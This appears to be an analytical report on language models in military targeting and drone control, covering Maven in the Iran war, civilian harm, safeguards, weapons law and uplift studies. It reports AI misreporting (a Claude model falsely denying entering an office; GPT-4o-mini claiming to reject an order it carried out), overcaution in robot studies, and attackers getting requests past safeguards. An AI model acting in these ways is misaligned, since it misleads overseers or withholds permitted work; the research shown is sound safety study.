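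According to Al-Monitor (2026), far more people can also use Maven because they can ask it questions in ordinary language. CSIS estimates that Maven had about 80,000 users in 2026, up from 20,000 in May 2025, but that estimate assumes the number kept doubling every six months, as Palantir says it had.

Accounts differ on what Claude did in the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. The Decoder, citing the Washington Post, describes a system that suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, writes that commanders could ask for lists of radar stations or missile batteries, then get new lists within minutes of a damage report. Vision of Humanity describes a smaller role for Claude, turning intelligence reports into plain language for officers. The larger claims are about the Maven system,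 which includes Claude, and Maven's other software could have supplied the coordinates. It remains unconfirmed whether Claude proposed targets, ranked them or mostly summarised documents.

The figures for Maven's speed have the same problem.

| Figure | Basis | What it shows about the language model |
|---|---|---|
| About 20 people matched a targeting team of more than 2,000 from the Iraq war | Assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024, quoted by CSIS | Very little, because Palantir announced that it would bring Claude to classified networks only in November 2024 |
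| Targeting ten times faster with computer vision, and five times faster again with language models | One unnamed official in Manson's book | A large gain, if the official is right |
| More than 1,000 targets struck in the first 24 hours of the war | CSIS, which calls it ten times what was possible before Maven | Unknown, because the figure is for all of Maven and the forces using it |
| More than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days | White House count, reported by Klare | Unknown, for the same reason |

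The unnamed official's estimate is the only one that separates language models from computer vision. If a targeting task took 100 minutes by hand and the two gains multiply, computer vision would cut the time to ten minutes, and adding a language model would cut it to two. The language model would account for only eight of the 98 minutes saved, but the same officers could handle five times as many targets in a day as with computer vision alone. The official did not explain how either gain was measured.

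The first day of the war was also unusual. The average afterwards was about 320 targets a day, less than a third of the first day's total, and officers had presumably prepared many of the early targets before the war. By July the head of US Central Command had reportedly told the White House that the target list was mostly exhausted (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). Finding more targets faster would have helped little by then, and Iran was still attacking US forces in November.

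### More strikes and less time to check them

Faster targeting can increase civilian deaths even if each strike is as accurate as before:

civilian deaths = number of strikes × average deaths per strike

Figures from Somalia make it possible to separate the effect of more strikes from the effect of more deaths per strike. The US military introduced Maven's computer vision there in December 2017, years before Maven had a language model. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) reports that Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, counted 64 alleged US strikes in the two years before and 153 in the two years after. The minimum number of civilian deaths rose from 25 to 79. Strikes rose by a factor of 2.4 and deaths per strike by a factor of 1.3, so most of the rise in deaths came from the larger number of strikes.

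These figures don't show that Maven caused either increase. President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities" shortly before Maven arrived, and the number of strikes that used Maven is still classified. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) concludes more narrowly that there is no evidence the software reduced harm. It also describes a 2019 US raid in Syria in which Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and maimed a third, who said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected the survivor's claim.

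On the first day of the war with Iran, a US missile hit a girls' primary school in Minab. O'Connor reports 156 deaths, including 120 children, while Klare reports more than 170. US intelligence maps did not show that the building, once part of a military base, had become a school. Officials told the New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, but O'Connor cites later reports of ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, so nobody outside it can tell whether a language model or any other AI contributed.

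An out-of-date map would mislead an officer even without AI. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI that copies existing tasks can speed up the same errors. A model could also help prevent these errors, for example by comparing each target with recent pictures, but Lewis says armed forces rarely ask for such features.

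Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it properly. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London research institute, warns in Klare's article that this bias could make approving a target a formality. Witnesses told the US Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Israeli officers who spoke of checking a name from Lavender for about 20 seconds described the same danger in software that needed no language model. All of this evidence is testimony and expert opinion, and it does not show how often officers accept a wrong recommendation from Maven.

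Simple arithmetic shows why the danger should grow with speed:

checking time per target = number of officers × time each spends checking / number of targets

If 20 people each spent 12 hours only checking targets, they could spend about 14 minutes on each of 1,000 targets. If a language model let the same team produce 5,000 targets, they would have less than three minutes for each. The staffing figures are invented, but the problem is general, because an army that uses the software to save staff has fewer people to check the software's output.

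A language model may also make checking harder. An officer can check a yellow box by looking at the picture inside it, but has to go back to the original reports to find out what the model left out of a summary. Armed forces could measure over-reliance by planting known errors in the target list for an exercise and counting how many the officers catch. No such test of Maven appears to be public.

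### Orders that leave something out

In *AI and the Limits of Natural Language for Command*, a paper from the Australian Army Research Centre, Freestone argues that everyday language is a poor way to command machines, however good the model becomes. A programming language makes the programmer state everything the computer needs, whereas people using everyday language leave much unsaid because they share a situation, a culture and the earlier parts of a conversation.

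Freestone's example is a request to book a flight for "next Wednesday", at about seven. The booking system needs an exact date and time, so the model has to supply what the traveller left vague. The same happens when an orchestrator fills in a structured call to a drone. The Line Bravo order doesn't define a threat or specify whether the craft should report, follow or attack one that crosses the line. A better model may guess correctly more often, but it can't recover information that is missing from both the order and its other inputs.

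Armed forces learned the danger of vague orders from human misunderstandings. Freestone cites the Charge of the Light Brigade in the Crimean War, a disaster that followed a vague order. Soldiers now use fixed formats for orders, code words with a single meaning, and readback, in which the listener repeats the message. Donovan wants people to work "the way they already command", but trained officers already command in language much stricter than everyday speech. Freestone recommends structured formats for instructions to language models where practical, which would partly return to the menus that Donovan wants to leave behind.

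Donovan also says that the human must always have "a clear understanding of what the system is doing and why". Giving orders in plain language doesn't achieve this by itself, because an order gives the human no information about what the machine is doing. The model can explain its actions in readable sentences, but these may be false. Bhamidipaty and colleagues found that a Claude model falsely denied entering a private office. A map of the vehicles' actual positions would be a better check, provided the radio links work. The contest guidance addresses part of this problem by requiring the software to show realistically when contact is poor, "preventing false assumptions of control".

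Freestone's main remedy is back briefing, in which the system restates the order in its own words and waits for the user to confirm it. Fury's approval step does roughly this. For the Line Bravo order, a useful restatement would be "I will treat any armed vehicle as a threat and report it, but not attack it". The commander could then correct the definition of a threat before anything moved.

Back briefing takes time, which reduces the number of machines one person can direct. If each drone needs a one-minute decision every ten minutes, one person can direct ten drones. Adding 30 seconds to each decision for reading and confirming a restatement cuts that to six. These times are invented, but a claim about span of control means little unless it specifies how much checking is included. Commanders in the OFFSET exercise directed dozens of robots from a menu, so a language-model system would have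 to let them direct more than that, with its confirmation step switched on, to be an improvement.

Back briefing can't help when a model needs clarification but jamming has cut its radio link. Breaking Defense reports that the orchestrator should adapt its plan to new information without stopping to ask a person, and that it may have to work when it can't reach one. A model that can't get clarification must guess or follow a preset rule, such as returning to base when in doubt. The rule is safer, but it gives up some of the flexibility that the language model was supposed to provide.

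Freestone argues from linguistics and military history, without running any trials, and the paper's claim that models are unreliable is partly out of date. People also command other people in ordinary language, often successfully, and a model can ask questions much as a junior officer would. The argument is strongest for orders with missing information and much weaker for orders that are merely hard for a model to interpret.

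Freestone also advises against letting AI agents give each other instructions in ordinary language, because misunderstandings can accumulate and a false instruction planted by an enemy can spread. Fury appears to do this when it gives each vehicle's model a task in ordinary language. Designers could keep ordinary language for the commander and use a fixed format for messages between machines.

### Who answers for a mistake

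A language model can't be court-martialed. Freestone concludes that models can't hold a place in a chain of command, should never issue orders, and should act on the outside world only after a person has approved the action. Responsibility then stays with people, but a spoken order can make it harder to decide who is responsible.

Suppose Fury had struck the wrong truck. The commander approved a plan that described the right truck, the supervisor had seconds to intervene, and the company built the model that interpreted the order. If the commander had used a menu, a record would show which type of target they selected. With a spoken order, investigators need all three of the commander's words, the model's restatement and the calls it sent to each vehicle to tell whether the commander gave the wrong order or the model misinterpreted it.

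Freestone suggests making personnel responsible for misunderstandings, so they have a reason to check a model's output before acting on it. That could work for an officer who approves one plan and has time to read it. An officer with three minutes for each target would still take the blame for mistakes, but often couldn't realistically find them.

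## What limits the harm, and which safeguards work at which point?

Someone who wants to hurt people with a machine has to obtain it, make it work, keep it on course in wind and under jamming, and reach the target before anyone intervenes. Some people fail at each step, and a language model helps much more with some steps than with others.

### Between intention and harm

Anyone can buy an ordinary drone, but most countries control explosives and other dangerous materials, which a language model can't produce. Anthropic expects material shortages to remain a constraint, but leaves it to future research whether models help people overcome them. Models do help with some of the work around buying, such as paperwork, though somebody still has to sell and ship the goods. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) mentions people who used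 Claude to support weapons-related procurement.

The shortage of materials protects people from bombs far better than from stalkers, because shops sell everything needed to follow someone with a camera drone.

Testing is another obstacle. Anthropic writes that nothing substitutes for hardware tests when a system has to work on a battlefield, and the failed rocket in Yemen and Smith's crashed drone both support this. A model can reduce the number of real flights. In Anthropic's simulated strikes, only Opus 5 wrote its own small simulation and tried its programs there before using a launch. The remaining flights still need space, use up machines and may attract attention.

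When a language model on a remote server directs a drone live, the drone needs a working data link, which gives a defender one more thing to jam. Software that runs on the drone doesn't need that link, and a former Pentagon official writing in War on the Rocks gives this as a reason armies need AI-enabled weapons. A language model can help write such software, but false satellite signals still defeat most of what it writes. In Anthropic's simulations, even the best models did poorly when the false position drifted slowly away from the true one.

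A language model can write software that helps a small drone cope with wind, but it can't make the motors stronger, so bad weather still limits what the drone can do. Not all models write such software well. Sonnet 5's programs failed even the easiest of Anthropic's simulated routes because of wind.

A language model could make a plot harder or easier to detect. Plotters who once had to hire a programmer may no longer need one, which would leave one fewer person who could go to the police. But unlike reading a textbook, asking a company's model for help leaves a record with the company. Nobody appears to have measured either effect.

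### Where each safeguard acts

Safeguards differ in whether they still work once a program is finished, and in who controls them.

| Safeguard | If a model directs the machine live | If a model wrote the software beforehand | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals and classifiers on a company's servers | Can block each order | Can block the request for code | The company |
| Account ban | Stops further orders | Leaves finished software running | The company |
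| Refusals in a downloaded model | Can block an order | Can block the request for code | The user |
| Speed and zone limits in the machine | Apply to every order | Apply if the new software leaves them in place | The manufacturer or owner |
| Counter-drone defences | Work as they do against any drone | Work as they do against any drone | The defender |

### Refusing a robot's orders

*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) tested how often language models refuse harmful orders when they control a robot. Nakao and Takemoto simulated a hospital attendant with 11 skills in a room with three patients, a nurse and medical equipment. They gave 270 harmful instructions to each of 72 models, the newest from April 2026. The instructions included pushing a patient out of bed, giving one patient another's medicine and ignoring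 an emergency alarm. A model could refuse or reply with a command in a fixed format. GPT-5.4 judged whether each response broke the American Medical Association's ethical principles.

On average, the models broke them 54.4 per cent of the time, with individual models ranging from 6.3 to 98.1 per cent. The median was 23.7 per cent for models that companies keep on their own servers and 72.8 per cent for open-weight models. Newer and larger models broke them less often, so the models of late 2026 would probably have lower rates. GPT-family models wrote most of the instructions and judged the answers, and the researchers checked only 45 responses by hand, so the exact rates are less certain than the large gap between the two groups.

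A model could get a low score by refusing everything. To check for this, the researchers rewrote every instruction as a harmless one, and the models refused 11.9 per cent of the harmless versions on average. Across all 72 models, those that refused more harmful instructions did not refuse more harmless ones. Within the Claude family, models that refused more harmful instructions also refused more harmless ones, and Claude Opus 4.6 refused a third of the harmless instructions.

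The models refused theft and vandalism more reliably than orders to adjust a device or delay an emergency response, which can sound like ordinary hospital instructions. One harmful order was to increase the oxygen supply on a life-support machine immediately. A doctor might give the same order, and it was harmful only because nobody had authorised it. Similarly, a film crew or a stalker might say "Follow the white van". A model that only translates orders has no information beyond their wording, so refusals should work worst for short, plain commands.

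Nakao and Takemoto also argue that controlling a robot may itself make models less likely to refuse. Earlier research found that models which reliably refuse harmful requests in ordinary text refuse less often when they have to answer in a fixed format, and robots usually need commands in such a format. This is plausible, but their experiment doesn't test it, because every model used the same command format. A direct test would give each model the same 270 instructions twice, once asking for a written plan and once for robot commands. Designers can also make the problem worse by limiting a translator to a list of function names that doesn't include one for "refuse", which leaves it no way to decline an order.

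Reminding the 17 worst models to behave responsibly lowered their average violation rate only from 90.1 to 84.6 per cent. The reminder raised one small medical model's refusals of harmless instructions from 7 to 96 per cent. Determined users can also circumvent refusals, and the test instructions were not designed to do so.

### Classifiers and bans

A misuse classifier is a separate program that checks a language model's inputs or outputs for signs of misuse. After finding that people were using Claude to develop weapons, Anthropic added new classifiers to detect this. It expects them to be imperfect because the same engineering also has harmless uses. For example, a program that keeps a drone steady in wind is useful to both surveyors and attackers.

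Classifiers should work better against engineering help than against live direction. Someone who wants a whole program usually has to explain what it is for, correct it and report how the tests went, which gives a classifier far more evidence than a five-word order does. Even so, some of the Yemeni rocket group's requests got past Anthropic's safeguards.

Bans come later still. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence* page says the company detects suspicious activity, investigates it, bans the accounts and then uses the findings to improve its classifiers. The improved classifiers can make the next group's work harder even when the banned group keeps its software. The Next Web reports that the misuse cases involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and that only one involved its Fable or Mythos models. That case was distillation, in which somebody trains another model on a model's answers.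 Better safeguards could explain why the other cases didn't involve Fable or Mythos, but so could fewer users or a shorter time on the market.

### When no company is watching

These safeguards don't work in the same way for a model that someone has downloaded or installed on a drone, because the developer can't see the orders, update a classifier or close an account. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, calls guardrails "modestly effective" for models on a company's servers and describes the behaviour of open models as unconstrained. He concludes that governments can't practically stop sophisticated users from misusing models, and should concentrate on the effects of that misuse.

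That conclusion is strongest for translation, because an attacker who only needs orders translated loses little by switching to a small model that runs on a laptop or on the drone itself. It is weaker for engineering, because the open-weight Kimi K3 wrote much worse strike software than Opus 5 in Anthropic's simulations. Refusals and bans can still deny people the best programming help, at least until open-weight models catch up. Anthropic warns against relying on the current gap for safety.

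### Limits outside the language model

In the September 2026 study by Bajrami and colleagues, safety rules written into the prompt failed most often with the small open-weight model qwen3:8b, which broke them 156 times in five sessions of 100 commands. GPT-4o-mini once moved the robot at half speed with a person 60 centimetres away, but wrote in its reply that it had rejected the order.

The better models failed more often through excess caution than by breaking rules. In each session, an operator asked the robot 17 times to exceed 30 per cent of its top speed, the limit near a person. The right response was to slow down rather than refuse. With the full conversation in view, Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly refused, and slowed the robot fewer than two times per session on average. Claude Haiku 4.5 never slowed it in three sessions, but did so 13 to 15 times in each of the other two. After a disconnected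 camera came back on, GPT-4o-mini sometimes kept refusing to move for up to eight commands. In a simulator, a larger local model broke no rules, but it refused 62 per cent of commands to do so.

When all three hosted models received only recent messages and a summary of the rest, they made fewer mistakes such as refusing without cause or skipping a sensor check. But GPT-4o-mini's violations nearly doubled, from 3.8 to 7.2 per session. These models are small and fairly old, and newer ones may judge better.

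Slow responses are a more lasting problem. The hosted models typically took four to six seconds to handle a command, while the rule for a failed camera allowed half a second to respond. Bajrami and colleagues therefore recommend that ordinary software enforce every limit that a sensor can measure. A speed limiter would also prevent much of the excess caution, because it would reduce a command for 60 per cent speed to 30 per cent and let the robot continue. They would keep the language model for rules that no sensor can check, such as not handing someone a tool blade-first, but have not yet tested how well models follow these rules.

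Plan checkers try to cover that kind of rule by examining the whole plan before the robot moves. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2026) compared its own checker, RuleGraph, with several others on two sets of orders. The first set had 70 purely harmful orders. The second had 97 longer orders, most of which hid something harmful among legitimate tasks, and the right response to these was to drop the harmful part and do the rest.

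| Checker | Harmful plans let through, 70 harmful orders | Same, when the attacker can see the checker's decisions | Harmful plans let through, 97 longer orders | Longer orders handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6% | Not tested | 100% | 0% |
| RoboGuard | 5.7% | 10.0% | 9.3% | 16.5% |
| SafePlan | 2.9% | 8.6% | 5.2% | 19.6% |
| RuleGraph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 83.5% |

The older checkers stopped most of the harmful plans, but they handled fewer than a fifth of the longer orders correctly, often because they rejected the whole order. RuleGraph splits an order into parts, checks each part in context and plans only for the legitimate ones. It had no failures in 97 attempts, but its true failure rate could still be about 3 per cent. The main tests also used one older model, GPT-4o, and assessed written plans rather than a robot's actions.

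Adding more checks helps less than simple arithmetic suggests. If two checks fail independently, then

share of harmful orders that get through = share the first check misses × share the second check misses

Safety checks often share mistakes, so a combination of them can let through more harmful orders than their separate miss rates suggest. If their mistakes were independent, a model that misses 20 per cent of harmful orders and a checker that misses 5 per cent would together let through only 1 per cent. Taheri and colleagues found that SafePlan's later stages rely on a description of the task from an earlier stage, so a harmful order that gets past the start can pass the later stages too. RoboGuard used a language model to write its safety rules, and in one test the model wrote a rule against switching an oven off when the danger was leaving it on. A speed limiter in the motor software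 works without interpreting the order, so it is less likely to fail for the same reason as the model.

These limits mostly protect a robot's owner from accidents and from other people's instructions. An owner who means harm has no reason to install a plan checker. A manufacturer can build in speed and zone limits that are hard to remove, but a drone can stay within both while its owner uses it to follow someone home.

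### Defences at the target

Many countries require drones to identify themselves. In the United States, most drones that need registration must broadcast an identification number and their position. The broadcast helps guards tell a surveyor's drone from an unknown one and helps police find careless pilots. It is much less useful against someone who ignores the rule, whether or not they direct the drone through a language model.

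Counter-drone defences don't depend on the attacker's cooperation or on whether a person, a downloaded model or a finished program controls the drone, so they fit Rescorla's advice to deal with the effects of misuse well. But each defence works against only some drones. Jamming can stop a drone that needs its radio link, but one that guides itself over the last stretch of its flight may keep going, so defenders also need ways to bring drones down physically.

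Defenders also need permission to buy and use counter-drone weapons. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that a Pentagon memo from November 2026 is meant to reform the historically lengthy approval process. Faster approval would help military bases, but a person followed down the street by a cheap camera drone has no such defences.

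### Do weapons rules cover a translator?

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last updated in 2023. It requires an extra review before anyone develops a system with a certain degree of autonomy. As Lawfare explains, it doesn't ban any weapons, though many people believe it does.

Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) explains the definitions in the Pentagon's directive. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon can engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The directive also requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but the Pentagon has deliberately left that phrase vague.

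The instruction an officer gives a drone through a language model can determine whether the weapon counts as semi-autonomous, even if the drone and the model stay the same. If the officer marks one truck on a map and orders a strike on it, the officer has selected the target, so the weapon is semi-autonomous, as it would be if the order came through a menu. The answer is less clear if the officer orders a strike on any armed vehicle that crosses a line. The Pentagon's examples of a specific target group are narrow, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. Just Security suggests that a category like "any armored vehicle" may be too broad, in which case the drone would be selecting its own targets.

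This makes a language interface harder to review than a menu. Reviewers can check every menu option before they approve a weapon, but not every sentence an officer might say. Restricting the model to predefined target categories, as designers could for the Line Bravo order, would give reviewers a list to check.

Circumstances can also change after the officer gives the order. Just Security describes a swarm that sets out to strike a tank formation seen 20 minutes earlier and finds the tanks have scattered. It is unclear whether the officer's approval still covers each tank. A translator without general reasoning would stop and report that the formation had gone, but a model that can replan might look for the tanks one by one. It would then be making a choice that the directive reserves for a person or an autonomous weapon.

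The directive's definitions apply to weapons, so they fit poorly when the language model is in planning software. According to Just Security, it is unclear how they would classify AI agents that gather information and propose courses of action to commanders. President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by early September 2026, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met that deadline, or whether an update would clarify how to classify these agents.

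International talks use a similar test. *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), defines autonomous weapons as ones that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. A program that only passes on an order to strike a marked truck falls outside this definition too. The ICRC also warns that users of autonomous weapons may not know who or what the weapon will strike, or when and where. It would be useful to ask whether users of a translator know these things, because an officer who gives a vague order may not, even though a person started the attack.

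The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. A group of government experts adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign for a treaty, counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate from the group's draft text.

The treaty's members met in Geneva in November and did not agree to start those negotiations. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". The members agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weaker wording to opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia, and notes that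 the wording leaves open whether any future measures would be legally binding.

Even a strong treaty would bind only the states that joined it, and Directive 3000.09 applies only to the US military. Neither covers someone who uses a shop-bought drone to stalk a former partner, but ordinary criminal law does, whether the stalker steers with a joystick or types instructions to a language model.

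## How large is the added harm, and could it be catastrophic?

Estimating the harm that attackers do in a year requires knowing how often people attempt an attack, what share of attempts succeed and how much harm each successful attack does.

expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance of success × average harm per success

The added harm is this figure with the language model minus the figure without it. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) apply this method to cyberattacks and biological weapons in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, adding up the differences across every kind of attack. They need to be added up because one method can replace another. If someone attacks with a drone instead of a car, drone attacks rise by one and car attacks fall by one, so the total changes only by the difference in harm between the two attacks.

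### A worked example

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that people in some country attempt 20 drone attacks a year with existing controls, and a fifth succeed. With a language model they attempt 30, and a quarter succeed, while the harm per successful attack stays the same.

| What the attackers use | Attempts | Chance of success | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing controls | 20 | 20% | 4 |
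| A fixed menu | 28 | 25% | 7 |
| A language model | 30 | 25% | 7.5 |

Successes rise from 4 to 7.5, which multiplies the harm by 1.875. Ten more attempts at the old success rate would give two of the extra successes, and a better success rate over the old 20 attempts would give one. The other half a success needs both changes, so ordinary arithmetic can't credit it to either. Logarithms avoid the problem because they turn multiplication into addition:

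log 1.875 = log 1.5 + log 1.25

More attempts account for 64.5 per cent of the increase (the first term). An experiment that measures how well people perform with a model would miss this part, because it can't measure how many more people would try.

Comparing the language model with a menu changes the answer much more. If a menu offering the same functions would have produced seven successes a year, the language model adds only half a success a year, which is a seventh of the apparent increase.

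*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) used the logarithmic split in models of nine kinds of cyberattack. It divided harm into the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, chance of success and damage per attack. No single factor was the main cause of the increase in all nine. Human experts supplied estimates for only one kind of attack, and language models simulating experts supplied the rest. Where the researchers could compare the two, the humans expected a much larger increase than the language models did, in some cases more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues therefore advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

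The size of the baseline can be just as uncertain. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were $16.6 billion. A 10 per cent increase would add $50 billion to the first figure and less than $2 billion to the second. Baselines for drone attacks are also uncertain because many failed attempts never become public.

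### Why the same model matters more to some attackers

A language model can save one attacker almost nothing and another most of the work. By Amdahl's law, with f as programming's share of the total effort and s as the speed-up from the model,

share of effort saved = f × (1 − 1/s)

Claude Opus 4.7 programmed a robot dog roughly 19 times as fast as a team of people using an older Claude, so this example uses 19 for s. If programming is 15 per cent of the effort, the model saves about 14 per cent of the total, and attackers who put all of that into further attempts could make 1.17 times as many. If programming is 80 per cent of the effort, the model saves about 76 per cent, and they could make 4.1 times as many.

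*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work that calls a step a bottleneck if it takes at least 10 per cent of an attack's resources. Programming would qualify in both cases, so we can't tell from the label alone how much a model helps.

Effort is also the wrong measure for someone who would never have finished. A lone amateur has to complete every step, so the chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose 5 per cent of amateurs can obtain the materials for a weapon, 10 per cent of those get the software working, and half of those get the machine to work outdoors. Then about one in 400 succeeds. If a model raises the software step to 90 per cent, about one in 44 succeeds, which is a ninefold increase, though nearly 98 per cent still fail. A stalker can buy everything in a shop, so the first step is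 close to certain, and the same improvement in software raises the chance of success from about 5 to about 45 per cent.

An armed group with machines, materials and practice is closer to the 80 per cent case, because software may be most of what it lacks. A state usually has engineers and working software, so the model adds very little to the chance that each attempt succeeds, but a state makes far more attempts. If it launches 100,000 drones a year, one extra percentage point of success means 1,000 more hits.

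| Attacker | Step that usually stops or slows them | Where a model could add most |
|---|---|---|
| Lone amateur | Materials and building, or only software if a shop-bought drone is enough | Finishing at all |
| Armed group | Software and skilled labour | More attempts, and better ones |
| State | Staff, factories and the opponent's defences | Small gains over many attempts |

Murray and colleagues found that AI did not consistently help either unskilled or skilled cyberattackers more. In two of their nine models, the AI systems of 2025 reduced the expected harm, partly because the simulated experts thought the tools would hinder attackers.

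The added harm also depends on who can access the model. Anterola and colleagues multiply the harm by 1 when anyone can use the model through its developer's servers, by less than 1 when the developer screens users, and potentially by more than 1 when people can download it. Like refusals and bans, access should matter much more for engineering help than for translation.

### Choosing what to compare with

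*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* introduced a widely used method for assessing marginal risk. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists its six steps: specify the threat, analyse the existing risk, analyse the existing defences, give evidence of the added risk, ask how hard that added risk is to defend against, and state the assumptions. For language models that direct drones, plenty of material exists for the first three steps, but almost none for the fourth, evidence of the added risk.

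Only one of the seven misuse studies that the method's developers examined in 2024 had a complete analysis. Goldstein and Sastry describe a typical gap in a 2023 exercise, in which students got a chatbot to suggest pathogens that could cause a pandemic. Policymakers took notice, but the exercise hadn't tested whether ordinary search tools would have done as well, and later studies that made the comparison had less clear results. In November 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* still found that most evaluations did not systematically compare models with existing tools.

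The choice of baseline can also hide a growing danger. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), some organisations compare a new model with an earlier state of the world, others with their own previous model or a competitor's. If each of ten releases adds 10 per cent to the harm from the one before, each comparison with the previous model shows only a small increase, but harm rises to 2.6 times its original level. One of the 16 people who run uplift studies interviewed by Paskov, Wei and colleagues for *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) called this a "boiling frog" problem.

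An estimate for drones should give the total harm as well as the language model's share, because most of the growth in harm could come from drones that don't use a language model, and the share alone would hide it. If the model's share of a fast-growing total were small, that would be good evidence against blaming language models, but it wouldn't be a reason to worry less about drones.

### An experiment with four conditions

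A sound uplift study would have the same people direct the same drones with existing controls (A), a menu (B), a language model limited to that menu (C) and a language model free to replan (D). Participants would include beginners and trained operators. Each would use all four in random order, and the layout of the test site would change each time so nobody could reuse an earlier route. This design works for live direction, where a task takes minutes. A study of engineering help would need separate groups, because people who had written a program once would remember how.

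Vaccaro and colleagues recommend also testing the model alone. If it does just as well without the person, the study has measured the model's ability rather than how much it helps someone.

Researchers can't recruit real attackers or assign harmful tasks, so they could ask participants to find a parked white van, photograph it, and keep it in view as it drives around a closed site. Some rounds would go as planned, while in others the van would leave or a lorry would block the view without warning. Researchers would use the planned rounds to score direction, measured as C − B in speed and correct instructions. They would use the rounds with surprises to score reasoning, measured as D − C in how often people recovered. Repeating both kinds of round with one, five and twenty drones would show whether language increases the number of drones one person can control.

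It is uncertain how well such tasks predict misuse. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest first checking that results on a harmless task predict results on similar tasks. One person Paskov and colleagues interviewed warned that finding no uplift on one route to harm doesn't rule out uplift on others. *STREAM (ChemBio)* notes that incentives may greatly change how participants perform, so the study should pay them for success.

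A fair comparison needs a good menu. If the designers spend far more time on the language interface than on the menu, C − B will measure that difference in effort. The two interfaces need equal testing, and participants need equal practice. The researchers also have to use the same version of the model throughout. One interviewee saw a model start refusing far more requests after an update. Such a change during the study would make early and late participants impossible to compare.

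Control groups that secretly use AI are a common problem in uplift studies. This is hardly a problem here, because a person can only choose from the options on the menu. It would matter more in a study of how much AI helps people with engineering.

Sample size is harder to get right. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed had a median of 110 participants. A study that split 110 people evenly between two conditions would miss a difference between true success rates of 50 and 70 per cent about four times in ten. Vaccaro and colleagues want a 95 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, which would take about 150 people per group for this difference and about 1,800 per group for the rise from 20 to 25 per cent in the worked example. Having each person use all four conditions would reduce these numbers by an amount that depends on how consistently people perform.

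Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold uplift as an example of the smallest effect worth detecting, which is too high for drones. Machine vision improved an average Ukrainian pilot's hit rate about fivefold, and much smaller gains would matter to anyone who makes many attempts. Researchers also disagree about how strong the evidence should be. Vaccaro and colleagues accept a 5 per cent chance of finding an effect when there is none, because missing a real danger is worse. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets the limit at 0.5 per cent for new claims, which would raise the number of people needed per group from 150 to about 230. Publishing the full range of plausible effects would let readers apply either standard.

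Two biology studies illustrate why such a study should use real machines. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised beginners' accuracy on computer-based tasks from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) put 153 beginners in a real laboratory for eight weeks. Of those with language models, 5.2 per cent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those with only the internet.

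Only nine people finished, so the result is compatible with anything from a large drop in success to a rise of about 2.6 times. People with language models got further at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, and newer models might also help more of them finish. A drone study should therefore score each stage, such as finding the van and framing it, as well as the final photograph. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) adds that researchers need to watch participants directly, for safety and to collect data.

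### Weapons that need no operator

Anterola and colleagues report that laws in California and New York define a catastrophic risk as one that could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. In his 2021 BBC Reith Lectures, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, presented the best-known argument that small autonomous weapons could cause harm on that scale.

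Russell regards weapons that find and attack people by themselves as potential weapons of mass destruction, even though each one may kill only one person, because they need no operators. A million rifles do little without a million people to fire them, and anyone who wants to kill on that scale has to recruit, feed and command an army. With autonomous weapons, a small group could launch as many as it could buy, and the number of deaths would depend on the number of weapons rather than the number of fighters.

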